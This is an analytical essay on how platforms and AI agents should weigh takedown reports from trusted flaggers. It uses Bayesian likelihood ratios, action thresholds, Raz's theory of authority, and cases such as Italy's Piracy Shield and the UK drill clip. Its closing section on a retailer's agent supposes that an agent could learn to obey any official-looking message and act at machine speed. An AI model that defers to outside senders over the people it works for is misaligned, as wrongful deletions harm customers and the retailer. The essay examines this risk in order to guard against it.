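Probability theory offers a standard way to work out how much a report should change the receiver's estimate. The receiver starts with how likely the claim was before the report, adjusts that for the strength of the report, and weighs the result against how bad each mistake would be. A human moderator does this intuitively, but a company setting policy for an AI agent has to choose numbers, or rules that imply them.

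### Bayes' rule and the strength of a report

Bayes' rule, an eighteenth-century theorem, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 5 per cent equals odds of 1 to 19. The rule is:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the sender would make this report if the claim were true, divided by the probability that the sender would make it if the claim were false. A report with a ratio of 1 is not evidence for or against the claim, because the sender was just as likely to send it either way.

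Suppose the furniture retailer's image filter marks some review photos as doubtful, and one in twenty of these is illegal. The probability that a marked photo is illegal, before any report, is 5 per cent. This is called the prior. The table covers 1,000 marked photos, 50 of them illegal and 950 lawful. Its figures, like the costs further on, are illustrative.

| Sender | Illegal photos reported | Lawful photos reported | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a reported photo is illegal |
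|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous visitors | 20 of 50 (40%) | 190 of 950 (20%) | 2 | 20 of 210 (9.5%) |
| Accredited hotline | 20 of 50 (40%) | 19 of 950 (2%) | 20 | 20 of 39 (51%) |

Working in odds gives the same answers. Multiplying odds of 1/19 by 2 gives 2/19, a probability of 9.5 per cent, and multiplying them by 20 gives 20/19, a probability of 51 per cent.

Both senders find the same number of illegal photos, so the hotline's report is stronger only because the hotline seldom reports a lawful one. Almost half its reports are still wrong, because it reports 2 per cent of lawful photos, and lawful photos far outnumber illegal ones. The prior therefore matters as much as the sender. The same hotline report would raise a prior of 50 per cent to 95 per cent, but a prior of one in a thousand to only 2 per cent.

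The last column of the table is the sender's precision for this kind of photo. A receiver that knew the precision could use it directly or calculate the likelihood ratio from it. A removal rate of 80 per cent is compatible with precisions of 87.5, 80 and 50 per cent, which imply likelihood ratios of 133, 76 and 19 if the prior is 5 per cent. A published removal rate can therefore leave a sevenfold uncertainty about how much a flagger's report should count.

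### When to act before checking

An estimate of 51 per cent does not settle what the agent should do with the photo. Suppose a person will review it eventually, and the agent only has to choose whether it stays visible until then. Hiding a lawful photo is a wrongful action, with cost A. Leaving an illegal photo visible is a wrongful inaction, with cost I. If p is the probability that the photo is illegal, hiding it has an expected cost of (1 − p)A, and leaving it has an expected cost of pI. Hiding is the better choice when pI is greater than (1 − p)A, which rearranges to:

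p > A / (A + I)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. The costs need no unit, because only their proportion matters.

A rude post about a minister in the week of an election may or may not be a criminal insult. If hiding a lawful post for a day is four times as bad as leaving an illegal one up for a day, the threshold for hiding the post is a 4/(4 + 1), or 80 per cent, probability that it is illegal. An accredited report that brings the probability to 51 per cent is not enough to hide the post, but it justifies a quick review. The expected harm while the post waits is pI, which is 0.51 after the accredited report and 0.095 after the anonymous one. A reviewer with time for only one should take the accredited report. This is a good argument for priority, but it depends on the flagger's accuracy rather than its rank.

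For a suspected picture of child abuse, the proportion might be 1 to 9, because hiding a customer's harmless photo for a few hours does little damage. That makes the threshold 10 per cent, so the hotline's report clearly justifies hiding the photo first and reviewing it afterwards. The anonymous report, at 9.5 per cent, falls just short. With these figures, accreditation changes the decision only if the threshold lies between 9.5 and 51 per cent, because outside that range both reports lead to the same decision.

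Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's model, which finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives this threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the formula above with H in place of A and B in place of I. The paper also extends its model to diagnostic tests, the medical counterpart of a quick review. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but they want near certainty before they start chemotherapy.

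The formula supports automatic suspension for pictures of child abuse and caution for insults to politicians. Advocates on both sides of the debate about trusted flaggers tend instead to propose one rule for all content. SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, encourages platforms to suspend reported content automatically, because trusted flaggers can supply context that platforms lack. The digital rights group EFF (2026), in joint comments with the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19, says platforms should not assume that a trusted flagger's notice justifies restricting content.

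The threshold also depends on how easily the receiver can undo the action. If the financial regulator warns the retailer's agent about a supplier, holding the next payment until an employee arrives in the morning does little harm if the warning is wrong. Cancelling the supplier's contract could leave the retailer without its autumn stock. A cautious designer would let the agent take a mild action on moderate evidence and leave the drastic one to a person.

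The receiver of a report can easily make two mistakes when deciding whether to act on it. The first is to use the probability that the report is true when the decision depends on something else, as with the regulator's request to stop a payment that the retailer may owe for chairs. The second is to consider only the harm to itself from a wrong decision. A platform risks liability if it leaves an illegal post up and risks little if it removes a lawful one, so it may remove posts that are only 10 per cent likely to be illegal, when a threshold of 80 per cent would be better for the public.

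The simple formula also treats the costs as fixed, whatever the probability. *The threshold model revisited* considers the case in which the costs vary with the probability. That seems realistic for online content, since the most clearly illegal posts are often the most harmful too.

### What changes the likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of an institution's reports varies by subject. A child-protection hotline has no special expertise in copyright, so its report of a pirated film deserves roughly the weight of a report from any other careful person. The ratio also varies by type of offence within a field. Appelman and Leerssen (2022) point out in *On "Trusted" Flaggers* that child abuse material is relatively easy to assess because it is illegal in any context, whereas assessing hate speech depends on context. REspect! im Netz had far more success with its reports of incitement than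 with those of insults to politicians, and a receiver would be unwise to assume that it is equally accurate on both.

A sender's track record is useful if a third party has judged its past reports and those reports resemble the new one. For example, two hundred correct reports of phishing sites are weak evidence that a defamation claim is correct.

Supporting evidence can make the sender's status irrelevant. If the regulator's message includes a link to the public register of licensed firms, the agent can go to the register and look up the supplier. After that, it doesn't matter whether the message came from the regulator or from one of the supplier's competitors. A receiver should therefore ask for evidence it can check before relying on the sender's reputation.

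The effect of several reports on the same item depends on whether they are independent. If two hotlines each have a ratio of 20 and examine a photo independently, the receiver can multiply the ratios. The odds become 400 to 19, a probability of 95 per cent, which passes even the 80 per cent threshold. If the second hotline only forwards the first one's finding, its report has a ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 51 per cent.

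Many cases fall in between. Suppose the second hotline looks at the photo after reading the first one's verdict, and confirms 90 per cent of correct verdicts and 60 per cent of incorrect ones. Its report has a ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and raises the probability from 51 to 61 per cent. The weight of the second report depends on how much more likely it is if the claim is true than if it is false, given that the first report already exists.

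Child-protection work regularly produces such repetition, for good reasons. Appelman and Leerssen describe how a hotline analyst who identifies a picture as child abuse reports it to the police and the platform. The hotline also adds the picture's digital fingerprint to databases that other services use to block copies. The retailer's agent could then receive a hotline notice, a police message and a database match for the same photo. If it multiplied three ratios of 20, it would arrive at 99.8 per cent, although only one person had assessed the picture.

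Shared software can have the same effect. Euroconsumers wants the EU guidelines to say that using AI-assisted detection may count as evidence of a flagger's expertise. The draft already accepts automated tools under human oversight. These tools may well make each flagger better, but five flaggers that use the same tool will tend to make the same mistakes. Senders should therefore state what they examined themselves and what they took from elsewhere, and receivers should count independent assessments rather than messages.

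### Cheap reports

A detailed, plausible report used to be evidence that a problem was real, because inventing one took hours and few people bothered. Language models remove most of that effort, so false reports become more common and look as careful as true ones. In the review photos example, suppose that generated complaints double the share of lawful photos that visitors report, from 20 to 40 per cent. The ratio of an anonymous report then halves, from 2 to 1, and the retailer learns nothing from such a report. The hotline's ratio is still 20, so its relative advantage has doubled although its accuracy is unchanged.

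The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reports of security flaws. In 2025 it attracted a stream of worthless machine-written reports. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, responded by adding a form on which people submitting reports had to declare whether they had used AI. After three or four reports, people stopped admitting it. Submitters also labelled every report critical, so the label had no value as evidence. The project ended the bounty in January 2026.

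In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg writes that junk reports were no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. About 15 or 16 per cent of reports described a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the flood of junk reports. Of the rest, many more than before identified an ordinary bug. In an informal poll, people from more than twenty other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they saw the same trend.

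This recovery limits how much the flood supports giving institutions extra weight. Curl's reports became more valuable without any accreditation, because the tools got better at finding real flaws. That made a report more likely where a flaw existed, as well as where none did. Even in the bad period, a rule that ignored every machine-written report would have discarded useful ones. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred machine-assisted reports that had led to corrections. Plausible but mistaken legal complaints could remain a problem for longer, though, because nobody can test whether an insult is criminal the way a developer can test a reported flaw against the code.

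Better reports also did not reduce the workload. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg wrote that by late May curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that he was working more than ever. With that many reports, the order in which people read them matters more, even if the average report is good. Stenberg also noticed very detailed duplicates, which he took as a sign that reporters were using AI. Ten duplicates may contain little more information than one report.

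### Evidence and authority

A report is a reason to believe something, however high its likelihood ratio, while an order from a legitimate authority is a reason to do something, whatever the recipient thinks of the order's merits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) calls authority over belief theoretical, with a doctor's diagnosis as its example, and authority over action practical. An accredited hotline that identifies an illegal picture resembles the doctor. But a receiver that defers to the hotline treats its report much like an order, and that deference needs a justification beyond the hotline's expertise.

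In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the service conception, is that an authority must serve the people who obey it. According to his normal justification thesis, it does so if they act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by using their own judgement. When an authority meets this condition, its directive pre-empts those reasons, meaning that it replaces them instead of being weighed alongside them.

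A small company such as the furniture retailer probably meets this condition when it receives a hotline's report on a suspected picture of child abuse. Its staff have no training in the subject, and Appelman and Leerssen observe that expert review can spare moderators from viewing traumatic and legally sensitive material. A large platform has its own specialists and can see the account's history. If it combines this information correctly with the notice, it should on average do better than if it relied on the notice alone. Raz's theory allows for this difference, because authority in his sense binds only those who would do better by following it, and only on the matters where they would.

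Critics of pre-emption say it cannot be rational to ignore the facts of a case. Raz replies that people should watch for cases where the directive is clearly wrong, and otherwise follow it without reopening the question. The retailer's agent should likewise defer rather than execute requests automatically, so that it still notices that the "illegal picture" is a photo of an armchair.

Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out two further conditions. One is the dependence thesis, which requires an authority to base its directive on the reasons that apply to the person who receives it. Accredited reports meet this condition only in part. A flagger considers whether a post is illegal, but the platform must also consider the harm of silencing a lawful speaker. Appelman and Leerssen cite Sebastian Schwemer's argument that trusted flaggers have a mandate to get content removed but no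 requirement to protect freedom of expression. The flagger's judgement might replace the platform's on whether a post is illegal, but not on how certain the platform should be before removing it.

The independence condition excludes matters on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, such as the choice of friends. Raz is concerned with personal autonomy, which a social media company can hardly claim. But the company is still responsible, as the European Commission notes, for verifying whether flagged content is illegal, and nobody would do this if the company always followed its flaggers.

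In 2006 Raz added that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Kirby finds passages elsewhere in Raz's work that suggest otherwise, and Placani criticises the requirement in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. If the requirement is right, most trusted flaggers do not yet meet it. Nobody has independently measured their precision, so a platform with competent staff cannot know that it would do better by following them. Accreditation proves only that an authority checked the flagger's competence.

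Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that the benefit of following someone is the wrong kind of reason for that person to have authority to demand obedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of a financial adviser whose clients would be richer if they always did as they were told. A client who ignores the advice may be foolish, but the adviser has no right to hold the client to account. Raz answers that a duty to follow a directive need not give anyone a right to rule. Darwall's point seems stronger for accredited reports, because a platform that ignores an accurate hotline may wrong the child in the picture without disobeying the hotline.

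Courts and authorities have practical authority when they issue orders under the Digital Services Act. EFF opposes trusted flagger status for police forces in general because they can already issue orders, and platforms might treat their notices as orders too. The police would then get the effect of an order without meeting the Act's conditions for one.

### People without an institution

Suppose a pensioner and a financial regulator report the same fraudulent investment page. The pensioner lost 8,000 euros to it and has the bank statements. If the receiver weighs reports by status, hers counts for a tenth as much as the regulator's, because she is grouped with pranksters and rivals of honest firms. That weight may be right for the group on average but far too low for her report.

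The bias would also favour institutions that already have power. Appelman and Leerssen conclude from their review of the evidence that trusted flagging mainly serves police forces and copyright owners, who have the political influence to demand recognition and the means to monitor content at scale. Civil society groups have no obvious source of funding for the work. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed trusted flaggers and found that accreditation can be cumbersome and that flaggers' workload grows while their resources stay the same. Euroconsumers complains that consumer organisations are only marginally represented. EFF worries about groups that cannot obtain the status, especially those outside the EU that know their own regions.

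Institutions can also help people who would otherwise be ignored. Appelman and Leerssen note that flaggers could represent groups whose complaints platforms neglect, and support individuals who lack the means to enforce their rights. The pensioner might get further through a consumer group than alone, but she can do that only if a group exists, has time and takes her case.

A better reply is to weight reports by the reporter's track record, and to let anyone build one. Status may be a weak guide to accuracy anyway. In the EU's 2021 monitoring of online hate speech, 1,306 of 4,353 notices went through channels reserved for trusted reporters. According to Appelman and Leerssen, these were only slightly more likely to lead to removal than notices from ordinary users. Removal is a poor measure of accuracy, but if trusted reporters were far more accurate, the gap in removal rates would probably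 have been larger.

Accreditation could raise the retailer's first estimate of a source's accuracy, but the source's record would then revise that estimate, and enough mistakes could cancel the advantage. The retailer could treat a new visitor as if 2 of 21 earlier reports had been correct, which matches the anonymous average of 9.5 per cent. The hotline would start at 51 per cent, as if 20 of 39 reports had been correct. If independent checks then found 36 of the visitor's next 40 reports correct, the visitor's estimate would rise to 38 of 61, or 62 per cent, which is above the hotline's starting estimate. If only 8 of the hotline's next 40 reports were correct, its estimate would fall to 28 of 79, or 35 per cent.

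This requires the receiver to check a random sample of reports from unknown senders, including many it would otherwise leave at the bottom of the queue, because newcomers could never build a record without those checks. It also requires stable identities. LWN notes that people Stenberg banned for sending machine-written reports to curl could open a new account the next day. If senders can shed a bad record that easily, the receiver has to keep the starting weight for strangers low, which disadvantages honest newcomers.

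Some people will never have a record of past reports. A woman who finds her intimate photos online may send only one report in her life. The receiver has only her evidence to judge, but if hiding the photos for a few hours would do little harm, her report alone may be enough to justify hiding them.

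## Wrongful removals when the receiver does not check

A receiver can avoid the work of assessing a report's evidence and the sender's record by simply doing what the sender asks. Article 22 gives trusted flaggers only priority, but the liability rules and the costs of moderation push platforms towards deferring to them.

### How priority turns into deference

When a trusted flagger clearly reports a post as illegal, the law treats the platform as knowing about the post. The platform then risks liability if it leaves the post up, which in copyright cases can mean damages or an injunction.

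A platform risks far less by removing a lawful post than by leaving an unlawful one up. Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, explain that disclaimers and the expense of litigation protect platforms from the users whose lawful posts they remove. Platforms worry more about occasional bad publicity. Over-removal is therefore often rational, even when the platform has no objection to the post.

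Review also takes staff time, and each check of an accurate sender's notice is less likely to prevent a wrongful removal. Suppose a check costs 5 euros and always gives the right answer. If 90 per cent of a flagger's notices are correct, the platform must check ten on average to prevent one wrongful removal, which costs 50 euros. If only 10 per cent of the public's notices are correct, preventing one costs about 5.60 euros. In general, if a check costs c and a sender's precision, the share of its notices that are correct, is q, preventing one wrongful removal costs c/(1 − q), which rises with the sender's accuracy. A platform that considers only its own costs therefore has the least reason to check its most accurate flaggers. Its calculation leaves out most of the harm from a wrongful removal, which falls on the person who loses a lawful post.

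A moderator who removes a post because a certified hotline reported it can use the certification as an excuse if someone complains, but one who keeps the post up has to defend their own judgement against an expert's.

Some field tests support this account. Fiala and Husovec describe one from 2004, in which a researcher named Nas posted an 1871 text by the Dutch writer Multatuli on a website and stated that it was in the public domain. Ten Dutch providers received a takedown demand from an invented rights holder, and seven complied. Another study found that removals of parodies followed the wishes of rights holders and did not change when the law on parody did. Nearly all such evidence concerns copyright, and Fiala and Husovec call the evidence on hate speech anecdotal. The invented rights holder also had no accreditation, so providers can comply without checking even when they don't know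 the sender.

### Piracy Shield

Italy has gone further by making automatic blocking a legal requirement. Its communications regulator, AGCOM, runs a platform called Piracy Shield to block illegal streams, at first mainly of live football. Under a 2023 law, an authorised rights holder enters the internet addresses behind a stream, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues explain in *90th Minute* that the rights holder must attach evidence, which the platform stores, but neither AGCOM nor the internet providers assess it before the block. The law makes the rights holder responsible for the claim's accuracy. At launch, nobody could ask for an address to be unblocked.

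A rights holder can enter a domain name or an IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. Thousands of unrelated websites can share one IP address. Cloudflare is a company that delivers web pages for other sites. In February 2024, less than a month after the platform started, a block on one of Cloudflare's IP addresses made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy.

On Saturday 19 October 2024, at 18:56, a rights holder entered drive.usercontent.google.com, which Google Drive and YouTube depend on. Both services went down in Italy for several hours, and some users had trouble throughout the next day because their systems had stored the block. ANSA's *Anti-piracy shield halts Google Drive* (2024) reported the mistake that Sunday. According to TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield Crisis Erupts as AGCOM Board Member Slams Huge Toll*, the error came from DAZN, a sports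 streaming service, and also disrupted an internet measurement system.

AGCOM formally warned DAZN. In its decision, quoted by Cronache della Campania (2024), it told DAZN, "as an accredited reporter", to take the utmost care with blocking requests and evidence, and threatened further measures if it did not. Anyone who had read the address would have seen Google's name in it. Thirty minutes was plenty of time for that, but under the system only the sender was responsible for checking.

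Parliament changed the law in the same month. Owners of blocked addresses can now ask AGCOM to lift a block, which takes up to five days. But AGCOM does not publish its list of blocked addresses, and it has reportedly rejected several freedom of information requests for it. It did not open a lookup website until 2025, and people can check only one address at a time, so owners have no reason to use it unless they suspect a block.

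Sommese and colleagues used a copy of the list leaked on GitHub, a site for sharing software. They checked its entries against AGCOM's lookup page and a similar one run by an Italian internet provider, and confirmed that 10,918 IP addresses and 42,654 domain names had been blocked at some point up to 4 June 2025. They then searched internet address records for websites that depended on a blocked address but were not on the list themselves. These records covered about 262 million domains and a further 1.8 billion names from security certificates. They could look for earlier damage only in the records of the 262 million domains. Finally, they opened the pages that still responded and classified them by hand.

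| Websites not on the list | Affected in June 2025 | Affected only earlier |
|---|---|---|
| All names found | 7,114 | 7,742 |
| Responding | 1,931 | 2,220 |
| Unrelated to streaming | 510 | 665 |
| Streaming | 617 | 411 |
| Could not be classified | 804 | 1,114 |

The classified groups in the last column add up to 30 fewer than the responding sites, too few to affect the main finding. At least 510 websites with no connection to streaming were wholly or partly blocked in June 2025, including those of a car mechanic, an accountant and a convent. The researchers call these figures a lower bound because they could not see every website and did not measure damage to services such as email.

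Blocks on 131 IP addresses, about 1.2 per cent of those on the list, caused 508 of the 510 cases. Most entries therefore did no damage that the researchers could detect. A rights holder could be right almost every time and still do a lot of harm, because the harm from one wrong entry depends on how many unrelated parties share the address.

Some of these blocks were probably correct at first. Pirates rent an address, abandon it after the block, and the hosting company gives it to someone else. A Portuguese hosting firm rented an address that had been on the list since February 2024. In May, 325 domain names that relied on it were disrupted for 16 days. The firm noticed that it had lost email contact with Italian customers and asked for a new address, without knowing why the old one had failed. Affected domains stayed that way for about 320 days on average. Almost 99 per cent of the IP addresses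 in the study were still blocked when it ended.

In France, the regulator verified a rights holder's claim before the block, and each block ended after a set time. Sommese and colleagues think the time limit probably explains why there were few complaints about collateral damage. France has since passed a bill that allows immediate blocking. The Italian system's speed may also have done little to stop the pirates. Of 6,630 blocked domain names that the researchers could follow, 4,039 later pointed to at least one new address not on the list.

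### Terrorism notices to the Internet Archive

Mistakes in official notices do less harm when the receiver has time to check them. The Internet Archive is a non-profit library of web pages, books and recordings. Its *Official EU Agencies Falsely Report More Than 550 Archive.org URLs* (2019) says that within about a week, a French police unit that reports online content sent the library lists that wrongly labelled at least 550 of its web addresses as terrorist propaganda. These included some of the site's most visited pages and the main collection page for all its books.

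A French government office that fights computer crime also gave the archive 24 hours to remove a commentary on the Quran, and said that it might otherwise start proceedings to block the site. The same commentary was on one of the police unit's lists, so two official bodies had flagged an item that the archive thought was plainly flagged by mistake. The police unit's emails had a Europol address because the unit used Europol's software, and the archive at first wrongly blamed Europol.

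The archive did not say how many notices it received in total, so the 550 errors do not give an error rate. They do show that a police unit does not always look at a page before reporting it, because it is hard to believe that anyone opened the archive's main book page and took it for propaganda.

When the emails arrived, the European Parliament was about to vote on a law that would require websites to remove reported terrorist content within one hour. The archive warned that it would have to take pages down automatically and review them afterwards. The EU adopted a one-hour rule in 2021, with penalties of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The rule applies to formal removal orders from national authorities, so notices like the French unit's would not trigger it. But if an authority made the same mistakes in an order, the receiver would have very little time to find them.

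### The police and a drill track

Even a review by specialists can fail if they depend on the sender for the decisive fact. In January 2022 an Instagram account with fewer than 1,000 followers posted 21 seconds of "Secrets Not Safe", a track by the London rapper Chinx (OS). The track was drill, a kind of rap that often describes violence and is popular among young Black people in Britain. London's Metropolitan Police emailed Meta, Instagram's owner, to ask it to review all content that included the track. The police said that the clip might provoke revenge between gangs, but did not allege that it was illegal.

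According to the Oversight Board's *UK drill music* (2022), Meta's rule on veiled threats required both a signal in the post itself, such as a reference to past violence, and confirmation from someone with local knowledge that the post could be threatening. The lyrics referred to a shooting in 2017, and the police, who had reported the clip, also provided the confirmation. Meta's own team misread the slang word "mash" as cannabis, while the Board's experts understood it to mean a gun.

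Meta removed the clip, and the user appealed. Meta does not normally allow appeals of decisions by its specialist teams, but it accepted this one because of a human error. An ordinary moderator who did not have the police's information found no violation and restored the clip. Eight days later the police wrote again, and Meta took the clip down a second time.

Meta also removed 52 other posts of the track by hand and added the clip to a database used to detect copies, which led to 112 automated removals by late August. The artist lost his account because removing his own post put him over Meta's limit for violations. Meta permanently deleted the account before the Board could ask for that case. The user who posted the clip was notified of the removals but did not learn that the police had requested them.

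The Board, an outside body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, overturned the removal in November 2022. It found too little evidence that a reference to a shooting five years earlier posed a danger, and thought Meta should have given more weight to the bravado common in drill music. It accepted that reasonable people might disagree about the clip. Its main complaint was that Meta had no proper procedure for such requests and did not require the police to meet minimum criteria.

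The Board also used a freedom of information request to find out how often the police made such requests. The police first gave figures that were far too low, and the Board's decision still contains them. The Oversight Board's *Freedom of Information Request* (2023) gives the corrected figures for June 2021 to May 2022. The police sent 992 requests about drill to social media and streaming companies, which led to 879 removals, a rate of 89 per cent. Meta received 28 of the requests and removed content in 24 cases, or 86 per cent. The original figures of 21 requests and 14 removals had put Meta's rate at 67 per cent, which made it look much more independent.

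All 992 requests concerned drill music, and the police had no written policy on how to make them. The Board had examined only one clip, so it could not tell how many of the 879 removals were wrong. But almost nine in ten requests led to a removal, even though the police could make them without considering the material illegal. This fits the prediction that companies tend to go along with an official sender.

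### Refusals and silence

Platforms often do not defer to trusted flaggers, whose own reports show many notices refused or left unanswered. A company resists when removals damage its product. Fiala and Husovec give the example of Google, which disputes many requests to delist search results under the "right to be forgotten" because gaps make a search engine less useful.

Ignoring a notice can also take less work than acting on it, so a pornography site that expects no penalty has little reason to comply. A company that considers only its own costs may therefore obey nearly every notice when it fears the law and ignore nearly every notice when it doesn't, without examining many in either case. The refusals show that platforms don't always obey accredited senders, but they are not evidence of careful review.

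### How often appeals reverse removals

Appeals should reveal wrongful removals, and platforms do reverse many of their own decisions. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports the European Commission's count that users contested 165 million moderation decisions within the platforms in the Act's first two years. The platforms reversed about 30 per cent of them, or nearly 50 million. Creatives Unite's *DSA* reports that out-of-court bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the closed cases.

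Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when the centre made nearly 1,800 decisions about removed content. In around two thirds of them the platform did not send the content, so the user won by default. In the nearly 600 cases that the centre could examine, it disagreed with the platform 52 per cent of the time. It overturned 65 per cent of removals under rules on restricted goods, and 45 per cent of removals for hate speech. It disagreed more often, in 63 per cent of cases, when a platform had left up reported content.

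*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, a Berlin dispute body, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of its concluded proceedings. Eder and Russo work for User Rights. That figure includes many cases that the platform lost because it did not supply the content. When User Rights could carry out a substantive legal review, the figure was 72.1 per cent.

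None of these percentages measures the share of all removals that are wrong, because most people never appeal, and people are more likely to appeal if they think they have a strong case. Fiala and Husovec cite data in which users contested fewer than 1 per cent of copyright removals. If users contest 1 per cent of removals and win half of their cases, the appeals show that 0.5 per cent of all removals were wrong, but not how many of the other 99 per cent were.

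The figures also do not separate removals that followed a trusted flagger's notice from other removals. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about whether a platform applied its own rules correctly, but not disputes about illegal content. Creatives Unite reports that in the first half of 2025, platforms based 99 per cent of their moderation decisions on their own rules. A removal that began with a trusted flagger's legal complaint can easily be counted among these, as most of HateAid's were, and the user may never learn who complained. Platforms could separate the figures by linking each successful appeal to the notice that led to the removal and publishing totals for trusted flaggers and for everyone else.

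A successful appeal may also change nothing, because the out-of-court decisions are not binding. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok ultimately handled content in line with User Rights' view in nearly 90 per cent of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13 per cent.

### An experiment with an outside referee

Fiala and Husovec tested in a laboratory whether an outside body could reduce over-removal if platforms had to pay for their mistakes. In the experiment, 148 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands played in pairs, one as a platform and the other as a creator, although the instructions did not use those words. The "platform" had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. Answering yes stood for taking content down, and answering no for keeping it up. Half the mazes had a solution.

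The payoffs were modeled on the unequal risks of real platforms. Each player started a round with ten tokens. A takedown cost the creator four tokens, whether or not it was correct, and cost the platform nothing. Each time the platform wrongly kept something up, its risk of losing all its earnings from that set of five rounds rose by ten percentage points. The creator could pay two tokens to protest, but three in four protests, chosen at random, had no effect. After the others, the platform could reconsider, and it lost one token only if it stood by its decision.

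All the students played 15 rounds under these rules. For the next 15, some continued as before, while others could also appeal a failed protest to a referee, a computer program that was always right. An appeal cost the creator five tokens. If it succeeded, the referee reversed the decision and the creator received eight tokens in compensation. The table compares the groups over the last 15 rounds. The shares in its first two rows were calculated from the published percentages.

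| Last 15 rounds | Without referee | With referee |
|---|---|---|
| Items that should stay, but the platform first took down | 57% | 37% |
| Items that should go, but the platform first kept up | 26% | 38% |
| Takedowns that the creator protested | 12% | 44% |
| Correct final outcomes | 58% | 75% |

Without a referee, the students learned to remove too much, and creators found that protesting was useless. The students' error rate rose from 28 per cent in the first half to 42 per cent in the second, and 72 per cent of the errors in the second half were wrongful takedowns.

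The referee reduced wrongful takedowns, but more items wrongly stayed up, which offset part of the gain. The overall accuracy of the platforms' first decisions did not improve by a statistically significant amount. It rose only for easy mazes, from 61 to 74 per cent correct. On hard mazes, where 15 seconds was probably too short, it stayed at about 55 per cent. Most of the improvement in final outcomes came from creators who appealed and won. The platforms earned less and the creators earned more, but their combined earnings did not change significantly.

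The rise from 58 to 75 per cent is partly a result of the design, because the experiment's referee never erred and its rulings always took effect. Real dispute bodies can err, and Meta seldom follows the decisions of User Rights. The experiment also had no accredited senders, so it could not test whether a sender's status makes platforms more likely to comply. Its more useful finding is that the prospect of paying for wrongful takedowns changed the direction of the platforms' errors but did not help them judge cases they had no time to understand.

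### Agents that act at machine speed

The furniture retailer's agent faces the same unequal risks as a platform. The retailer may be liable if the agent ignores a hotline's message about an illegal photo, but a customer whose lawful picture of a sofa is deleted probably won't sue. An agent with a general instruction to avoid legal trouble could easily learn to obey any message that looks official.

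But the agent has less reason to skip checks, because it can open the photo, compare it with the hotline's description and look at the customer's earlier posts in seconds. If a check costs 5 cents instead of 5 euros, preventing one wrongful removal by a flagger with 90 per cent precision costs 50 cents instead of 50 euros. The retailer could also give the agent a list of things it must never block or delete on an outsider's word, such as the retailer's payment system. When the decisive fact comes only from the sender, as in the drill case, fast checks help less and the agent should pass the matter to an employee.

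Agents can also spread a mistake quickly. An agent that deletes all copies of a reported photo can finish before any employee has read the hotline's message. If many shops use agents built on the same model, they may all make the same error at about the same time. Three of the ten Dutch providers left the Multatuli text online, but ten copies of one agent might all have removed it. Limiting how much an agent may delete because of a single report would contain the damage, but it would also slow the agent down when the report is right and there are many copies to delete.

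The agent should hide items and keep a copy instead of erasing them, because nobody can restore what it has erased, as the rapper's lost account shows. Its blocks should also expire. If the financial regulator reports that a supplier has no licence, the agent should check the public register again before each later payment, since the supplier may have obtained a licence by then.

Refusals are harder to correct than deletions. Suppose a regulator persuades an AI company to make its assistant decline all questions about an investment firm. No post is deleted, so nobody receives a statement of reasons. Users see only that the assistant won't answer, and the firm may never find out, like the website owners in Italy who didn't know they were on a secret list. The firm can contest the decision only if the company tells it about the restriction and the report behind it.

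## Who gets accredited and who controls them

Appeals correct individual mistakes, but they do little about an institution that makes few mistakes and picks its targets to suit somebody else. Suppose a trade association reports illegal products, but only those of its members' competitors. Every notice may be correct, yet the association is using a public privilege to win customers for its members. This is a form of capture, the use of the privilege to serve a government, funder, industry or cause instead of its stated purpose. Checking the notices for accuracy would not reveal capture, so it matters who gets the status, who pays for the work and who can influence it.

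The law offers limited protection, because Article 22 requires independence only from online platforms. The European Commission's draft guidelines add that coordinators should verify that applicants are free from "political or other influence". The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and rights groups, objects in its *GNI Submission on the Draft Commission Guidelines on Trusted Flaggers* that the draft does not explain what that means in practice.

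Scholars disagree about what trusted flagging mainly does. *There is literally zero funding* (Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin, 2026) summarises three views set out by Appelman and Leerssen. The first is that trusted flagging brings expertise and neglected groups into content moderation. The second is that it co-opts public and private power without making anyone accountable. The third is that it is mostly a show of inclusion that doesn't change who has control. All three can be true at once, because a children's helpline, a border agency and an anti-piracy firm can apply for the same status.

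### The state as flagger

On 27 October 2026 the European Commission proposed giving Frontex, the EU's border agency, a role in online content. The plan is part of a wider reform that would enlarge the agency's standing corps to 30,000 officers. According to *EU transforms Frontex into a high-tech deportation command centre* (2026), a critique by the campaign group Protect Not Surveil, the reform would also almost double the agency's budget, to nearly 12 billion euros for 2028 to 2034.

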